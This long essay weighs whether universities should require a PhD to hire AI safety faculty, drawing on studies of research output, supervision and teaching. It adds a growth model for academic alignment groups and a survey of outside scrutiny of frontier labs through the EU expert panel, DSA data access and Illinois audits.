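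A former doctoral student in technical AI safety in Germany makes the case against doing a PhD in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, written after quitting. The former student describes learning conditions very unlike the ones Gleave has in mind. Projects take months or years, and a student may work alone, meeting once a week with a supervisor who may not be an expert on the topic. Academics also hear less than company researchers about which safety problems are urgent, and they lack the computing power for some experiments. The former student thinks most of their papers have no effect on the world.

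The low impact of academic papers is a better argument against starting a PhD than against requiring one. A department that hires people to publish papers may be quite happy with a degree that trains them to do so. The former student estimates that a PhD takes three to seven years, depending on the country, but that burden also falls mostly on the person doing the degree. The university loses out only if good people decide the degree isn't worth it and never apply.

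The complaint about supervision is more damaging to the university's reasoning. Gleave's 25 ideas in six months depend on having a good adviser, and Gleave admits that the quality of mentoring varies a lot and that where someone studies matters enormously. A rule that requires only a PhD treats a student who had years of close guidance the same as one who had almost none.

The former student agrees with Gleave that a PhD can build research taste, the ability to come up with ideas and judge them, because students are free to try their own ideas and see them fail. But people can learn this elsewhere. The former student points out that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees, though Gleave's impression is that most research leads at companies do have PhDs. Neither observation is strong evidence, since companies may have preferred to hire people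 with doctorates.

### Research by people with and without PhDs

Few computer science professors lack a PhD, so it is hard to compare those with and without one. Medicine allows a better comparison, because many medical researchers have only an MD. *Determining the Drivers of Academic Success in Surgery* (Valsangkar, Zimmers and colleagues, 2015) covers the publication and funding records of 3,850 faculty members in 55 American surgery departments. About 11% had a PhD, with or without an MD. The table gives median papers and citations, and the share who had ever held a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American public funder of medical research.

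| Rank | Papers: PhD / MD only | Citations: PhD / MD only | NIH funding: PhD / MD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 23 / 13 | 507 / 161 | 37% / 17% |
| Associate professor | 75 / 36 | 1,553 / 543 | 58% / 20% |
| Full professor | 105 / 95 | 2,517 / 2,200 | 62% / 34% |

Junior faculty with PhDs had about twice as many papers as their colleagues and three times as many citations. Some of this gap is probably a difference in time for research, because many people with only an MD spend much of their week operating on patients, while PhDs made up at least three-quarters of the staff in research divisions. Universities also admit people to doctoral programmes because they already look promising, so some of these researchers might have published more even without the training.

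Among full professors, the gap in papers and citations between surgeons with and without PhDs is small. Those without PhDs may catch up as they gain experience, or departments may promote only those who publish a lot. In either case, a committee would learn little more from the degree about a senior candidate with a long record, although professors with PhDs were still much more likely to have held NIH funding.

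The degree may also affect what kind of research people do. Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, compared 120 empirical studies of law by authors with PhDs and by authors who had only a law degree. Those without PhDs were twice as likely to create new datasets and to work with legal source materials, while those with PhDs more often ran statistical analyses on existing data. A department that hired only one group would get less of the other's kind of work. The engineer might bring a similar benefit, because she has seen how a frontier lab trains and tests its models, but law is a distant comparison.

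### Comparing applicants

A hiring committee that has never met an applicant wants evidence from people with no stake in the decision. Someone with a new PhD from a British university has usually satisfied at least one outside examiner. A manager may know far more about an engineer's work than any examiner learns from a thesis, but may not be free to describe it. Committees would also struggle to compare praise from different companies.

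Once everyone on a shortlist has a PhD, though, the degree can't help the committee choose between them. It also isn't a reliable sign that someone can work independently. *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022) sorted computer scientists into three groups by how independent they were after their PhDs. The most independent group had already been more independent as students, but had published about as much during their PhDs as the least independent group. The least independent group took roughly a year and a half longer to graduate than the other groups.

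A committee that wants to know whether a person can work without a supervisor should therefore look at what they have done without one. It can do this for an engineer too, by asking her who chose the problem in each of her papers and sending the papers to researchers who have never worked with her. British universities already do much of this when they award a PhD by published work. A department could use the same method for hiring without making her enrol for a degree.

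Judging research talent directly takes more effort than checking for a PhD. L Rudolf L, another commenter on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, doubted that there is any quick, easy test for it comparable to a programming interview. Without one, hiring committees must either rely on signals such as well-cited papers or ask experts to judge the person's ideas, which experts do well mainly in their own area. If a department has far more applicants than its professors can assess closely, some rough screen is hard to avoid.

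But the screen could accept either a PhD or a certain amount of published research. An engineer with four first-author papers would pass, and the professors would read her papers at the next stage as they would anyone else's. For people who publish, this rule would work about as well as requiring the degree. It wouldn't help someone whose best work is confidential, because the committee has no good way to judge that work.

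A fixed requirement is also harder to abuse. A committee that decides what counts as equivalent experience can hold a friend's former colleague to a looser standard than a stranger. The department could limit this by writing down what it will accept before applications arrive, as York partly did.

### Responsibility for students and money

A university has to be able to act if a project leader misspends a grant or neglects a student. It can discipline or dismiss an employee whatever degrees they hold. For this reason, universities' rules often depend more on the job than on the degree. Sheffield, for example, bars postdocs from being primary supervisors.

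The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has given large amounts of public money to researchers without PhDs. *National Institutes of Health Funding in Internal Medicine* covers 5,089 R01 grants made between 2008 and 2017. R01s are the NIH's standard awards for independent projects, and these averaged about $469,000. MDs received 62.4% of them and PhDs 36.3%, and 17.7% went to people with both degrees. Even if the MD figure includes everyone with both degrees, about 45% of the grants went to physicians without a PhD.

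The share is lower among ear, nose and throat specialists. *Otolaryngology Surgeon‐Scientists* identified 251 faculty members in that field who had active NIH projects in September 2024, and about a quarter of them had an MD but no PhD.

These physicians differ somewhat from an engineer with a master's because they have a demanding professional degree and could lose their licences for serious misconduct. The figures also show only who received grants, not how well they managed them. But medical schools and the NIH have had decades to demand PhDs if physicians without them had proved unfit to hold grants.

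A university might reasonably worry that the engineer would go back to a frontier lab, at several times the salary, and leave her doctoral students without a supervisor. Requiring a PhD would give the university little protection, since most new computing PhDs also go to industry. A contract lasting as long as her students' courses would help more, as would a second supervisor from the start.

### Whether credentials predict how students do

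The university also wants its students to do well, and might require the degree because it expects people with PhDs to supervise better. The largest relevant study, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), looks at supervisors' career stage. It matched 250,838 doctoral graduates and advisers at 312 American universities. The students graduated between 2006 and 2019, and the study followed their publications and careers for five years afterwards.

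Students of early-career advisers published more and were cited more than students of mid-career or late-career advisers, during and after the PhD. Their odds of getting a faculty post at an American university were 16.2% higher than those of students with mid-career advisers and 27.5% higher than those of students with late-career advisers. In mathematics and computing, however, students of senior advisers were more likely to go on working independently with the adviser's collaborators. Among graduates in those subjects who became faculty, students of mid-career advisers had 36% higher odds of reaching a university ranked in the top 11–20% than students of early-career advisers.

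Hong and colleagues checked whether early-career advisers were simply better at publishing. When they controlled for the advisers' own records, the gap in students' citations shrank but the gap in how much students published did not, so closer mentoring may be part of the explanation. However, students weren't assigned to advisers at random, and ambitious students may have looked for young professors who were eager to establish themselves.

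This might mildly reassure universities about hiring an engineer who has never supervised a doctoral student, since new assistant professors have little supervising experience either and their students do well. But new professors have usually finished their own PhDs fairly recently, and remembering what a PhD was like may be part of why they supervise well. The study can't rule this out because it doesn't compare advisers with and without doctorates.

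Research on undergraduate teaching comes closer to testing the degree itself. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. All introductory calculus professors used the same syllabus and exams, and each marked the same questions for every class, so they couldn't improve their own class's results by marking generously. Students had to take later courses that built on calculus, so Carrell and West could see whether the effect of a good teacher lasted.

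The data covered 90 calculus instructors, 31% of whom had a terminal degree. Instructors with the degree were 0.28 standard deviations less effective than the others at raising marks in the calculus course and 0.38 more effective at raising marks in later courses, where a standard deviation measures how much effectiveness varied between instructors. The standard error was 0.27 in both cases, so either difference could easily be chance. Instructors with more than three years of teaching experience were 0.79 less effective than the others in the calculus course and 0.66 more effective in later ones, and both differences were statistically significant. The experienced instructors may have taught less to the exam and given students a deeper understanding.

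A Dutch business school also assigned students to tutorial groups at random. In *Are Professors Worth It?*, Feld, Salamanca and Zölitz (2020) found no relationship there between an instructor's academic rank and students' results, either in the course or later. According to a summary by IZA, a research institute that published an early version of the paper, students taught by professors got no better grades than those taught by graduate students and other lower-ranked instructors.

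Neither teaching study covers research supervision, where knowing how to do research surely matters more than it does in first-year calculus. But they are the best-designed studies of the group, because random assignment stops good students from choosing good teachers. They provide little reason to think that undergraduates would be taught worse in a department that accepted an engineer's experience in place of a PhD.

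### Examining other people's doctorates

Someone who has written and defended a thesis should have a better idea of how much to expect from other people's. UC Davis applies much the same principle to its dissertation committees.

This is a decent reason to want examiners with doctorates, but it doesn't follow that every professor in the department needs one. If a department of 60 hired two people without PhDs, it could still fill every examining committee with people who have one. American advisers usually chair the committee that judges the thesis, but a department could give an adviser without a PhD a co-chair, as San Diego does for adjunct professors. British supervisors don't normally examine their own students, and Taylor found that most British universities don't require even the main supervisor to have a doctorate.

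American law schools have traditionally appointed many professors without PhDs. ABA Journal's *At top law schools, law profs with PhDs and little legal experience* reports another of LoPucki's findings, that about 29% of tenure-track faculty at the 26 top-ranked schools had both a law degree and a PhD. This is only a partial counterexample, because the professors mostly examine students for the professional law degree, which they generally hold themselves.

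Of the entry-level professors these schools hired from 2011 to 2015, 48% had both degrees, and the share was 67% among those hired since the start of 2014. Teaching future lawyers doesn't require a PhD, so the schools must have wanted it for something else, probably research. LoPucki worries that the change could take law professors further from legal practice. The hiring pattern also suggests that departments can make a PhD close to necessary through many separate hiring decisions, even if their advertisements include an equivalence clause.

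### How AI changes the value of doctoral training

A doctoral student spends much of the week programming, running experiments and analysing results. As AI systems take on more of this work, deciding which experiments to run becomes a larger part of a researcher's job. In a November 2026 notice for a short research residency, Anthropic wrote that framing a research agenda and judging what is worth doing increasingly matter most in AI research. It added that senior people in quantitative fields often already excel at both.

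Gleave's main argument for the PhD is that doctoral students learn to choose good ideas. But Anthropic evidently expects to find this judgement in people who have never been academics, since it invited technical founders and senior engineers to apply as well as professors. The notice is also an advertisement, so Anthropic has a reason to flatter the people it wants to recruit. Residents will start with problems that Anthropic's own researchers have outlined.

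Doctoral training also covers only part of the judgement that AI safety needs. Gleave thinks a PhD teaches students very well to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to help them judge whether the result would matter for safety. Students can learn to judge this from people around them who care about alignment, or from workshops and internships. A new PhD from a department with no safety research may be worse at it than an engineer who has spent eight years seeing which safety methods a frontier lab uses.

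Even experienced safety researchers often disagree about which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked them to compare pairs of research proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before giving final scores, and the test kept only labels they were highly confident in. On the resulting 92 pairs, the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic's Fable 5 model agreed with the researchers on 60%.

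Universities still seem to need people to make these choices, given the model's score. The human score is a reason for hiring committees to be cautious, because two good judges could easily disagree about an applicant's research plans even after discussing them. A committee should probably give more weight to what the engineer has already found than to what she proposes to do next.

A similar test could show whether doctoral training improves this kind of judgement. Researchers could give the same proposals to doctoral students in their first and final years, and to engineers with equally long careers in safety. They would have to account for dropouts, since the final-year group might do better only because weaker students had left. Agreement with senior researchers is also an imperfect measure, because they may be wrong.

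Faster experiments could weaken Gleave's argument in another way. If AI systems cut the time to test an idea from six months to two weeks, someone without a mentor could learn from about 25 failed ideas in a year. They still wouldn't hear a mentor's reasons, and quick experiments can't answer some safety questions. But the advantage of having an adviser would be smaller than it was when Gleave wrote.

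The length of a PhD also matters more if AI is advancing quickly. Gleave thought that becoming a research lead took about five years, and that this looked unattractive to anyone who expected AI to transform the world in that time. At the median American pace of 5.7 years, someone who starts a computing PhD in autumn 2027 will finish in 2033. If a university accepted the engineer's experience in place of a PhD, she could be supervising her own students by the time that person had chosen a thesis topic.

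## What the requirement does to the growth of academic alignment groups

Professors train the doctoral students who may later replace them, so the number of academic alignment groups depends on how many graduates become professors and how many professors leave. The PhD requirement slows growth by adding years of training before someone can lead a group. A simple model helps compare that delay with other limits on growth, such as funding and competition from frontier labs.

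### A model of how the field grows

Let F be the number of professors who supervise doctoral students in AI safety, s the number of students each has at a time, and T the number of years a PhD takes. If every student finishes, Fs/T of them graduate each year. A share p of the graduates become safety professors, and a share d of the existing safety professors leave each year. The number of professors then grows at a yearly rate of ps/T − d.

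As an illustration, suppose 60 AI safety professors each have five PhD students, a PhD takes 5.5 years, and one graduate in ten becomes a safety professor. About 55 students then graduate each year and five or six of them become professors, which adds about 9% to the number of professors. If 5% of professors leave each year, their number grows by about 4% a year and doubles in about 17 years. Their number shrinks if more than about 9% leave each year.

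The table changes one value at a time.

| Change to the illustrative values | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1% |
| A PhD takes 4 years | 7.5% |
| Each professor has four students | 2.3% |
| 5% of graduates become safety professors | −0.5% |
| 8% of professors leave each year | 1.1% |

A shorter PhD would help a lot, but it couldn't fully make up for graduates going elsewhere. If 5% of graduates became safety professors, the field would grow by only about 1% a year, even with a four-year PhD.

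Real growth would be slower than 4%, because new professors start without students. This year's graduates began their PhDs 5.5 years ago, when there were fewer professors to take them. With this delay, the growth rate g satisfies g = (ps/T)e^(−gT) − d. Using the same illustrative values, g is about 2.8% a year and the field takes 25 years to double. If every future professor also spent two years as a postdoc, growth would be about 2.5%. The delay doesn't change the departure rate at which growth stops, which is about 9%.

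### Real figures from computing departments

Nobody seems to publish a count of professors who work on AI safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, gives 4,220 tenure-track faculty across all of computing in the United States and Canada in 2024–25. Sixty safety professors would be 1.4% of them. The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that far more than 60 academics would like to work on alignment, though many may have done little so far. In the model, F affects the number of new professors but not the growth rate, so a bad guess for F has a limited effect.

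The other values are easier to check, at least for computing as a whole. The median computing doctorate in the United States takes 5.7 years, close to the illustrative 5.5. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) gives a training time of five to eight years.

The illustration overstates the number of graduates. With five students and a 5.5-year PhD, each professor would produce 0.91 graduates a year, but CRA reports that the median programme awards about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor. Some professors have few students, and some students drop out or take longer. In 2025, the departments whose doctoral programmes CRA has followed since 2020 had 10,056 computer science doctoral students and 1,351 graduates, or one graduate for every 7.4 students. Growing enrolment explains part of that ratio, since newer students haven't had time to finish. A professor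 with an active AI safety group may also have more students than the median.

One in ten is a reasonable guess for p, the share of graduates who become professors. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that departments filled 303 assistant professor posts in 2025. About a third of the recruits whose background was reported came from another university, so around 200 of the 303 were probably new to the profession. Departments in the same survey awarded 2,198 computing doctorates, or about eleven for each new professor. This is only a rough check, because some recruits earned their PhDs abroad or years earlier. For AI safety, p could be lower, since some graduates who become professors will switch to other subjects.

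A departure rate of 5% is also plausible. CRA's departments lost 267 faculty members in 2025, but 101 of them took academic jobs elsewhere. The other 166, most of whom retired, would be about 4% of the tenure-track faculty in Stanford HAI's count. The two sources don't cover exactly the same departments, and some of the 166 may have held teaching posts.

At 0.45 graduates per professor a year, with one in eleven graduates becoming a professor and 4% of professors leaving each year, computing faculty would almost exactly replace themselves. In the 89 departments whose faculty CRA has tracked since 2020, the number of tenure-track professors rose by about 12% in five years, despite a fall of nearly 5% in 2025 that affected all three ranks. That fall is not fully consistent with the rest of the survey, in which departments filled 360 tenure-track posts and lost only 267 people, so any estimate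 based on these figures is rough.

Departments shrank that year, although the forecasts in Stanford HAI's report were for tenure-track numbers to grow by about 7%. Departments now expect 11.5% more assistant professors next year, and they may be too optimistic again.

### Professors who move into safety

In the model so far, every new safety professor has trained under an existing one. An established professor of machine learning or physics could start supervising safety students much sooner, because she already has a doctorate and a post. Learning the subject would probably take her between a few months and two years, which is less time than another PhD.

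If one in a thousand tenure-track computing professors moved into safety each year, the field would gain about four professors a year, close to the five or six that 60 groups would train themselves. First-year growth in the illustration would rise from 4% to nearly 11%. After ten years there would be almost 140 safety professors instead of about 90, if we ignore the delay before new professors have graduates.

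Recruits from other subjects could also keep the field going if many safety professors left. If 12% left each year, 60 groups that relied only on their own graduates would slowly disappear, but with four professors a year arriving from other subjects, the number of groups would slowly rise towards about 140.

*We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a 2023 post by a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, predicted that public interest would bring many academics into the field. The student admitted that the evidence was thin. One faculty member at Amsterdam wanted to design a course covering scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check), and four others had started reading about extinction risk from AI with an open mind.

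Several people who replied to the post doubted that these academics would work on alignment. One argued that computer science conferences mostly favor papers that show something works or explain something already observed, so students and professors would choose near-term problems. Another expected academics to prefer topics such as interpretability and robustness (how well a model holds up when somebody tries to make it fail). The number of safety professors could therefore grow much faster than the number who work on systems that pursue unintended goals.

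Another reply was that computer scientists will accept someone without a degree as a legitimate researcher if they follow academic customs. That may well be true for papers and workshops, but the frontier-lab engineer from the earlier example could have a whole department's respect and still be ineligible for a post in it.

### The pull of the frontier labs

Labs can slow the growth of academic groups by hiring new graduates, which lowers p, or by hiring professors, which raises d. In computing, academia loses most of these people at graduation. About 61% of new computing PhDs went to industry in 2025, whereas only 20 of the 267 departing faculty members took jobs outside academia. Those 20 were about 0.5% of tenure-track faculty.

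The figures for AI are a little more encouraging for universities. According to Stanford HAI, industry hired 280 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share fell from 77% to 65%. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of an academic brain drain, but many of those 145 probably became postdocs and could still leave for industry. The change may also have been short-lived. In CRA's survey, the share of all new computing PhDs going into academia fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

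Safety professors may leave more often than other computing professors, because frontier labs want exactly what they know. The National Academies report includes a cautionary example from another small specialty, automated reasoning, which uses software to prove statements by logic. Amazon reported in 2025 that it had hired most of the field's experts, hundreds of people, over the previous decade. Losses on that scale would hardly show in statistics for all of computing. If labs hired three of 60 safety professors each year, on top of the 5% who would leave anyway, growth of 4% would become a decline of about 1%.

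Labs can pay far more than universities. Anthropic's residency, which invited applications from professors until 22 November 2026, pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. A resident who stayed the maximum six months would earn $175,000 to $250,000, which is within the range UC San Diego advertised for a whole year. Residents also get a mentor, frontier models to work with and their own computing budget, and they don't need a background in machine learning.

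A residency could help or hurt universities. It can last as little as six weeks, so a physicist could spend a summer at Anthropic and then return to her university to start a safety group. But Anthropic is looking for people who want to move into this work full-time, and most of its full-time research jobs require living in San Francisco. If the physicist took one, a university would lose a potential safety professor, though the current number of safety professors wouldn't fall.

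Anthropic is also recruiting in subjects that supply many AI governance researchers. Its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* advertisement offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months' work to people in philosophy, economics, cognitive science, policy and law. Although the job is aimed largely at academics, applicants without a finished or nearly finished PhD can qualify with equivalent research experience.

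Labs train new researchers too. More than 200 people have taken part in the Anthropic Fellows Program since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. The program has taken more than 100 fellows a year, about twice the number of PhDs that 60 university groups would produce in the illustration. A fellow gets much less training than a doctoral student, and some fellows may already have had PhDs. But a newcomer who wants to do safety research no longer depends on a professor having a free place.

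### Admissions and research money in 2025 and 2026

Universities are training record numbers of computing PhDs but admitting fewer doctoral students. According to CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the number of computer science doctorates rose by 16.1% in 2024–25, while the number of new doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025–26. Most of the graduates were in the large classes admitted between 2020 and 2022, and CRA thinks the number of doctorates may be at or near its peak.

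More people want to do a computing PhD than there are places. Between 2022 and 2025, applications from abroad to the programmes that CRA tracks rose from 15,469 to 29,071, and domestic applications rose from 4,444 to 6,419. In 2025, all the departments in the survey together made 5,955 offers for 47,267 applications, or about one for every eight. An applicant's chance of getting in somewhere is higher, because many people apply to several universities.

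About 64% of new computer science doctoral students in American departments are foreign, which makes those departments vulnerable to changes in visa policy. CRA lists visa and immigration problems among the likely reasons for the wider fall in computing enrolment.

If safety groups also admitted 15% fewer students and the cut lasted, the 55 graduates a year in the illustration would become about 46, and growth would fall from 4% to under 3%. The drop wouldn't show until around 2031, when most students who started in autumn 2025 will finish. A university that wanted more safety professors by then couldn't quickly make up for the students it had turned away.

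Research money has been uncertain as well, at least in the United States. NEA's *Faculty Pay After the Pandemic* (2026), from a large American teachers' union, reports that many institutions have frozen hiring, cut tenure-track posts or relied more on temporary staff. It attributes this to uncertain funding and enrolment problems. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, by contrast reports a surge in tenured faculty hiring across all subjects in 2025. Both may be right if some universities hired while others froze hiring. Computing departments as a group didn't share in any surge.

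The uncertainty has already affected the career plans of young scientists in other fields. *Before the Exodus?* surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after major changes to US science funding began in early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from six months earlier. Biomedicine depends heavily on federal money. Alignment groups may be better protected because they can also apply to foundations and to programmes such as the Alignment Project.

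In the model, grants affect growth mainly by changing how many students each professor can pay for. If the other illustrative values stay the same, growth stops once professors have fewer than 2.75 students on average.

### What young mathematicians expect

Young researchers may also give up on academia because of AI itself. In October 2026 three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs in mathematics from nearly 60 institutions. According to DeepTech's Chinese news article *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the survey began as a questionnaire for their own department, and they had meant to write to the department about the problems AI was causing.

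Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026) reports that almost 70% of survey respondents thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than they had been a few months earlier, while 9% thought they were more likely to. It also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% of those who answered a question about jobs expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track post. Some respondents had stopped discussing unfinished work because they feared a colleague would use an AI model to solve the problem first.

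The respondents chose to take part, and worried people may have been keener to answer. The three students themselves say the sample isn't representative. Intentions can also change. Although 81% had considered changing their career or academic plans because of AI, only 8% had decided to do so. But they all answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so they might well be gloomier today.

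Doctoral students in alignment might react differently, because faster progress in AI gives them more reason to think their subject matters. But they have the same worry that AI will do their research, and labs are more eager to hire them. If similar doubts reduced the share of safety graduates who become professors from 10% to 8%, growth in the illustration would fall from 4% to about 2%.

Some of the mathematicians who leave could move into alignment. They would already have a doctorate or be close to one, so the PhD requirement would be less of an obstacle to them than to the engineer.

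### What limits growth most

In the model, the share of graduates who become professors (p) is fixed, but in practice it depends on how many posts departments open. If safety groups doubled their graduates and universities opened no more posts, p would halve and the field would grow no faster. In the illustration, there are about 55 graduates a year for five or six posts. Even if four in five graduates went to labs or elsewhere, about two would remain for every post.

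Departments sometimes fail to fill the posts they open. In CRA's survey, they tried to hire 388 assistant professors in 2025 and hired 303. Of the reasons departments gave for unfilled posts of any kind, 46% were that candidates had turned down their offers and 21% were that no candidate met their goals. The candidates who turned down offers presumably had PhDs, and they may have refused because of pay or a better offer from another university. Accepting applicants without doctorates would not change either.

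Computing power probably affects what groups can study more than how many groups there are, because a professor can supervise students without being able to train a frontier model. But if a lack of computing power leads students to join a lab, it lowers p, just as low pay does. Even some young mathematicians, whose work used to need very little equipment, now pay for their own tools. DeepTech reports that about 17% of those in the MIT survey spent $200 a month of their own money on the top ChatGPT subscription.

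In computing as a whole, then, growth is probably limited more by the number of posts, funding and refused offers than by the PhD requirement. The requirement's effect on AI safety is less clear, because a department that wants to start a safety group may be looking for somebody with years of experience in a young field. Many of those people work at frontier labs, and some don't have PhDs. The requirement could rule out two of the four people the department would most like to hire, even if dozens of recent graduates apply.

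### What a relaxed rule would change

Suppose universities accepted experience in place of a PhD, and one engineer a year became a safety professor as a result. If these engineers joined the 60 existing professors without displacing any graduates universities would have hired, growth in the illustration would rise from about 4% to nearly 6%. After ten years there would be about 102 safety professors instead of 90. The number would increase much more if four professors a year moved into safety from other subjects.

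If the engineer instead took a post that would have gone to a new PhD graduate, the number of professors would stay the same. The department might still gain, because she could bring experience the graduate lacked. She also wouldn't need to occupy a doctoral place for about six years, so someone else could have it.

Extra hires are most likely where a candidate brings funding, such as a foundation gift for a post in AI safety, or where a search would otherwise fail. The second route would add fairly few people. If relaxed rules had let departments fill one in ten of the 85 assistant professor posts left empty in 2025, they would have hired eight or nine more people across all of computing, an increase of about 3%.

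Engineers might also be more likely than other professors to go back to a lab. If 20% of them left each year, hiring one a year would never bring their number above about five. Those who left would still have trained students, but many of those students would need a new supervisor before they finished.

Universities could get a larger and faster increase by changing who may supervise. Suppose 15 research scientists already work in the 60 groups and their universities let each of them take five doctoral students. The number of supervisors would rise by a quarter as soon as the rules changed, and the number of graduates would eventually rise from about 55 a year to 68. Departments would not have to create any professorships, but someone would have to fund 75 more students. Many of the 15 would probably already have PhDs and have been barred from supervising only by their job titles.

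## What the requirement does to independent scrutiny of the frontier labs

Some university-trained researchers go on to check the frontier labs' work from outside. Outsiders mainly test models, check published safety claims, investigate incidents, advise governments and audit companies. Universities share most of this work with other organisations, so the PhD requirement can weaken scrutiny only where holding a university post affects that work.

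### Who scrutinises the labs

Anyone with an account can test a model that a lab has released. University groups publish many such tests, as do nonprofits such as METR, which evaluates what AI agents can do. Governments test models too, through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. In June 2026 Germany's National Security Council decided to set up an institute inspired by the British one, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

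Checking a safety claim often means repeating the experiment behind it. If a lab reports that a new training method makes its model less likely to deceive people, a university group can try the method on a model whose weights are free to download. This work suits professors, who can choose projects that no customer or donor has asked for.

Investigating an incident is harder from outside the lab, because an investigator needs the lab's internal records. An outsider can get them only at the lab's invitation or through a public authority that can demand them.

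Governments take advice from professors, nonprofit researchers and the staff of university policy centres, some of whom have no doctorate. Audits are the newest form of independent scrutiny, and Illinois will require them from 2028.

| Task | Who does it | Is a PhD a formal condition? | Is a university post a formal condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Academics, nonprofits, government institutes | No | No |
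| Checking published safety claims | Academics, nonprofits, government institutes | No | No |
| Investigating incidents | Nonprofits invited by a lab, public authorities | No | No |
| Advising governments | Academics, nonprofit researchers, policy centre staff | On the EU's AI panel, a PhD or equivalent experience | No |
| Auditing | Independent auditors | Not under the Illinois law | No |

The organisations that do this work can ask for a PhD when hiring, but they can also waive the requirement, as a nonprofit might for the frontier-lab engineer in the earlier example.

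### The EU's panel of AI experts

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel of 60 experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities. The panel can alert the AI Office to large-scale risks from general-purpose models. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required "A PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience". Applicants also needed professional experience and a proven scientific impact, so an engineer without a PhD whose best work was confidential would have had trouble qualifying even through equivalent experience.

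The rule on independence is much stricter than the rule on degrees. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one from the day they apply until their term ends. They must also declare any jobs, advisory roles and research support from interested organisations in the previous five years. The engineer would have to leave her lab before applying, even if she had a PhD.

At least four-fifths of the members should also be nationals of EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else.

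Most panel members are academics, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The rest come from public-sector bodies, civil society groups and independent research organisations. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and is now one of three panel members from the same Cambridge centre, as the Institute for Technology and Humanity reported. Adam Gleave of FAR AI and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, are also members.

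The pay arrangements may help explain why academics are in the majority. The Commission pays members only for particular tasks, such as drafting an opinion, and otherwise covers travel expenses. Members therefore need a salary from an employer that isn't an AI provider, which professors already have. So the PhD requirement for academic jobs may affect who can afford to serve, even though the panel itself accepts experience in place of a PhD.

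On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. It also discussed self-improving AI systems and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. An expert who had recently worked on these problems inside a lab would have been useful there, provided she no longer had ties to the company.

### Data about ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outside researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission added ChatGPT to these search engines on 31 August 2026, calling it a "hybrid service" (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The new obligations will apply to OpenAI from January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

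Article 40 of the DSA offers two kinds of access. Researchers who want non-public data must first get a national regulator to vet them. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They don't need any particular degree. The *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, also begin with affiliation, independence and funding.

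A research organisation doesn't have to be a university. The legal scholar Martin Husovec, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40*, reads the law as covering scientific research bodies anywhere in the world, if they are non-profit or reinvest all their profits in research. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy nonprofit, made one of the first requests, to find out whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites (*Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*).

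If the engineer joined a nonprofit that does research, she could apply on the same terms as a professor. Working alone, she couldn't get non-public data, but she might still have a claim to data publicly accessible on the service. The Commission has ruled against the social network X for restricting access to this public data. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the ruling confirms that platforms can't refuse researchers because of their affiliation or location.

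Access has been slow so far. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who had helped test the process, described significant remaining barriers. Regulators had received 49 applications for vetting by 19 May 2026, the European Commission reported after a meeting with researchers. A day later, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quoted a Commission official who said that nobody had yet obtained any data. By September, though, Vermeulen and Lemoine described AlgorithmWatch as already using its vetted access.

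The DSA is also more useful for studying ChatGPT's effects on society than for studying alignment. Its list of risks includes illegal content, harm to elections and harm to children. A researcher could use it to study how ChatGPT chooses its news sources. But it is unclear how far the rules apply beyond ChatGPT's search function, and the right to data doesn't let anyone examine a model that OpenAI hasn't released.

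### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires companies that develop the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year to hire an independent auditor annually. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The firm mentions no degree requirement.

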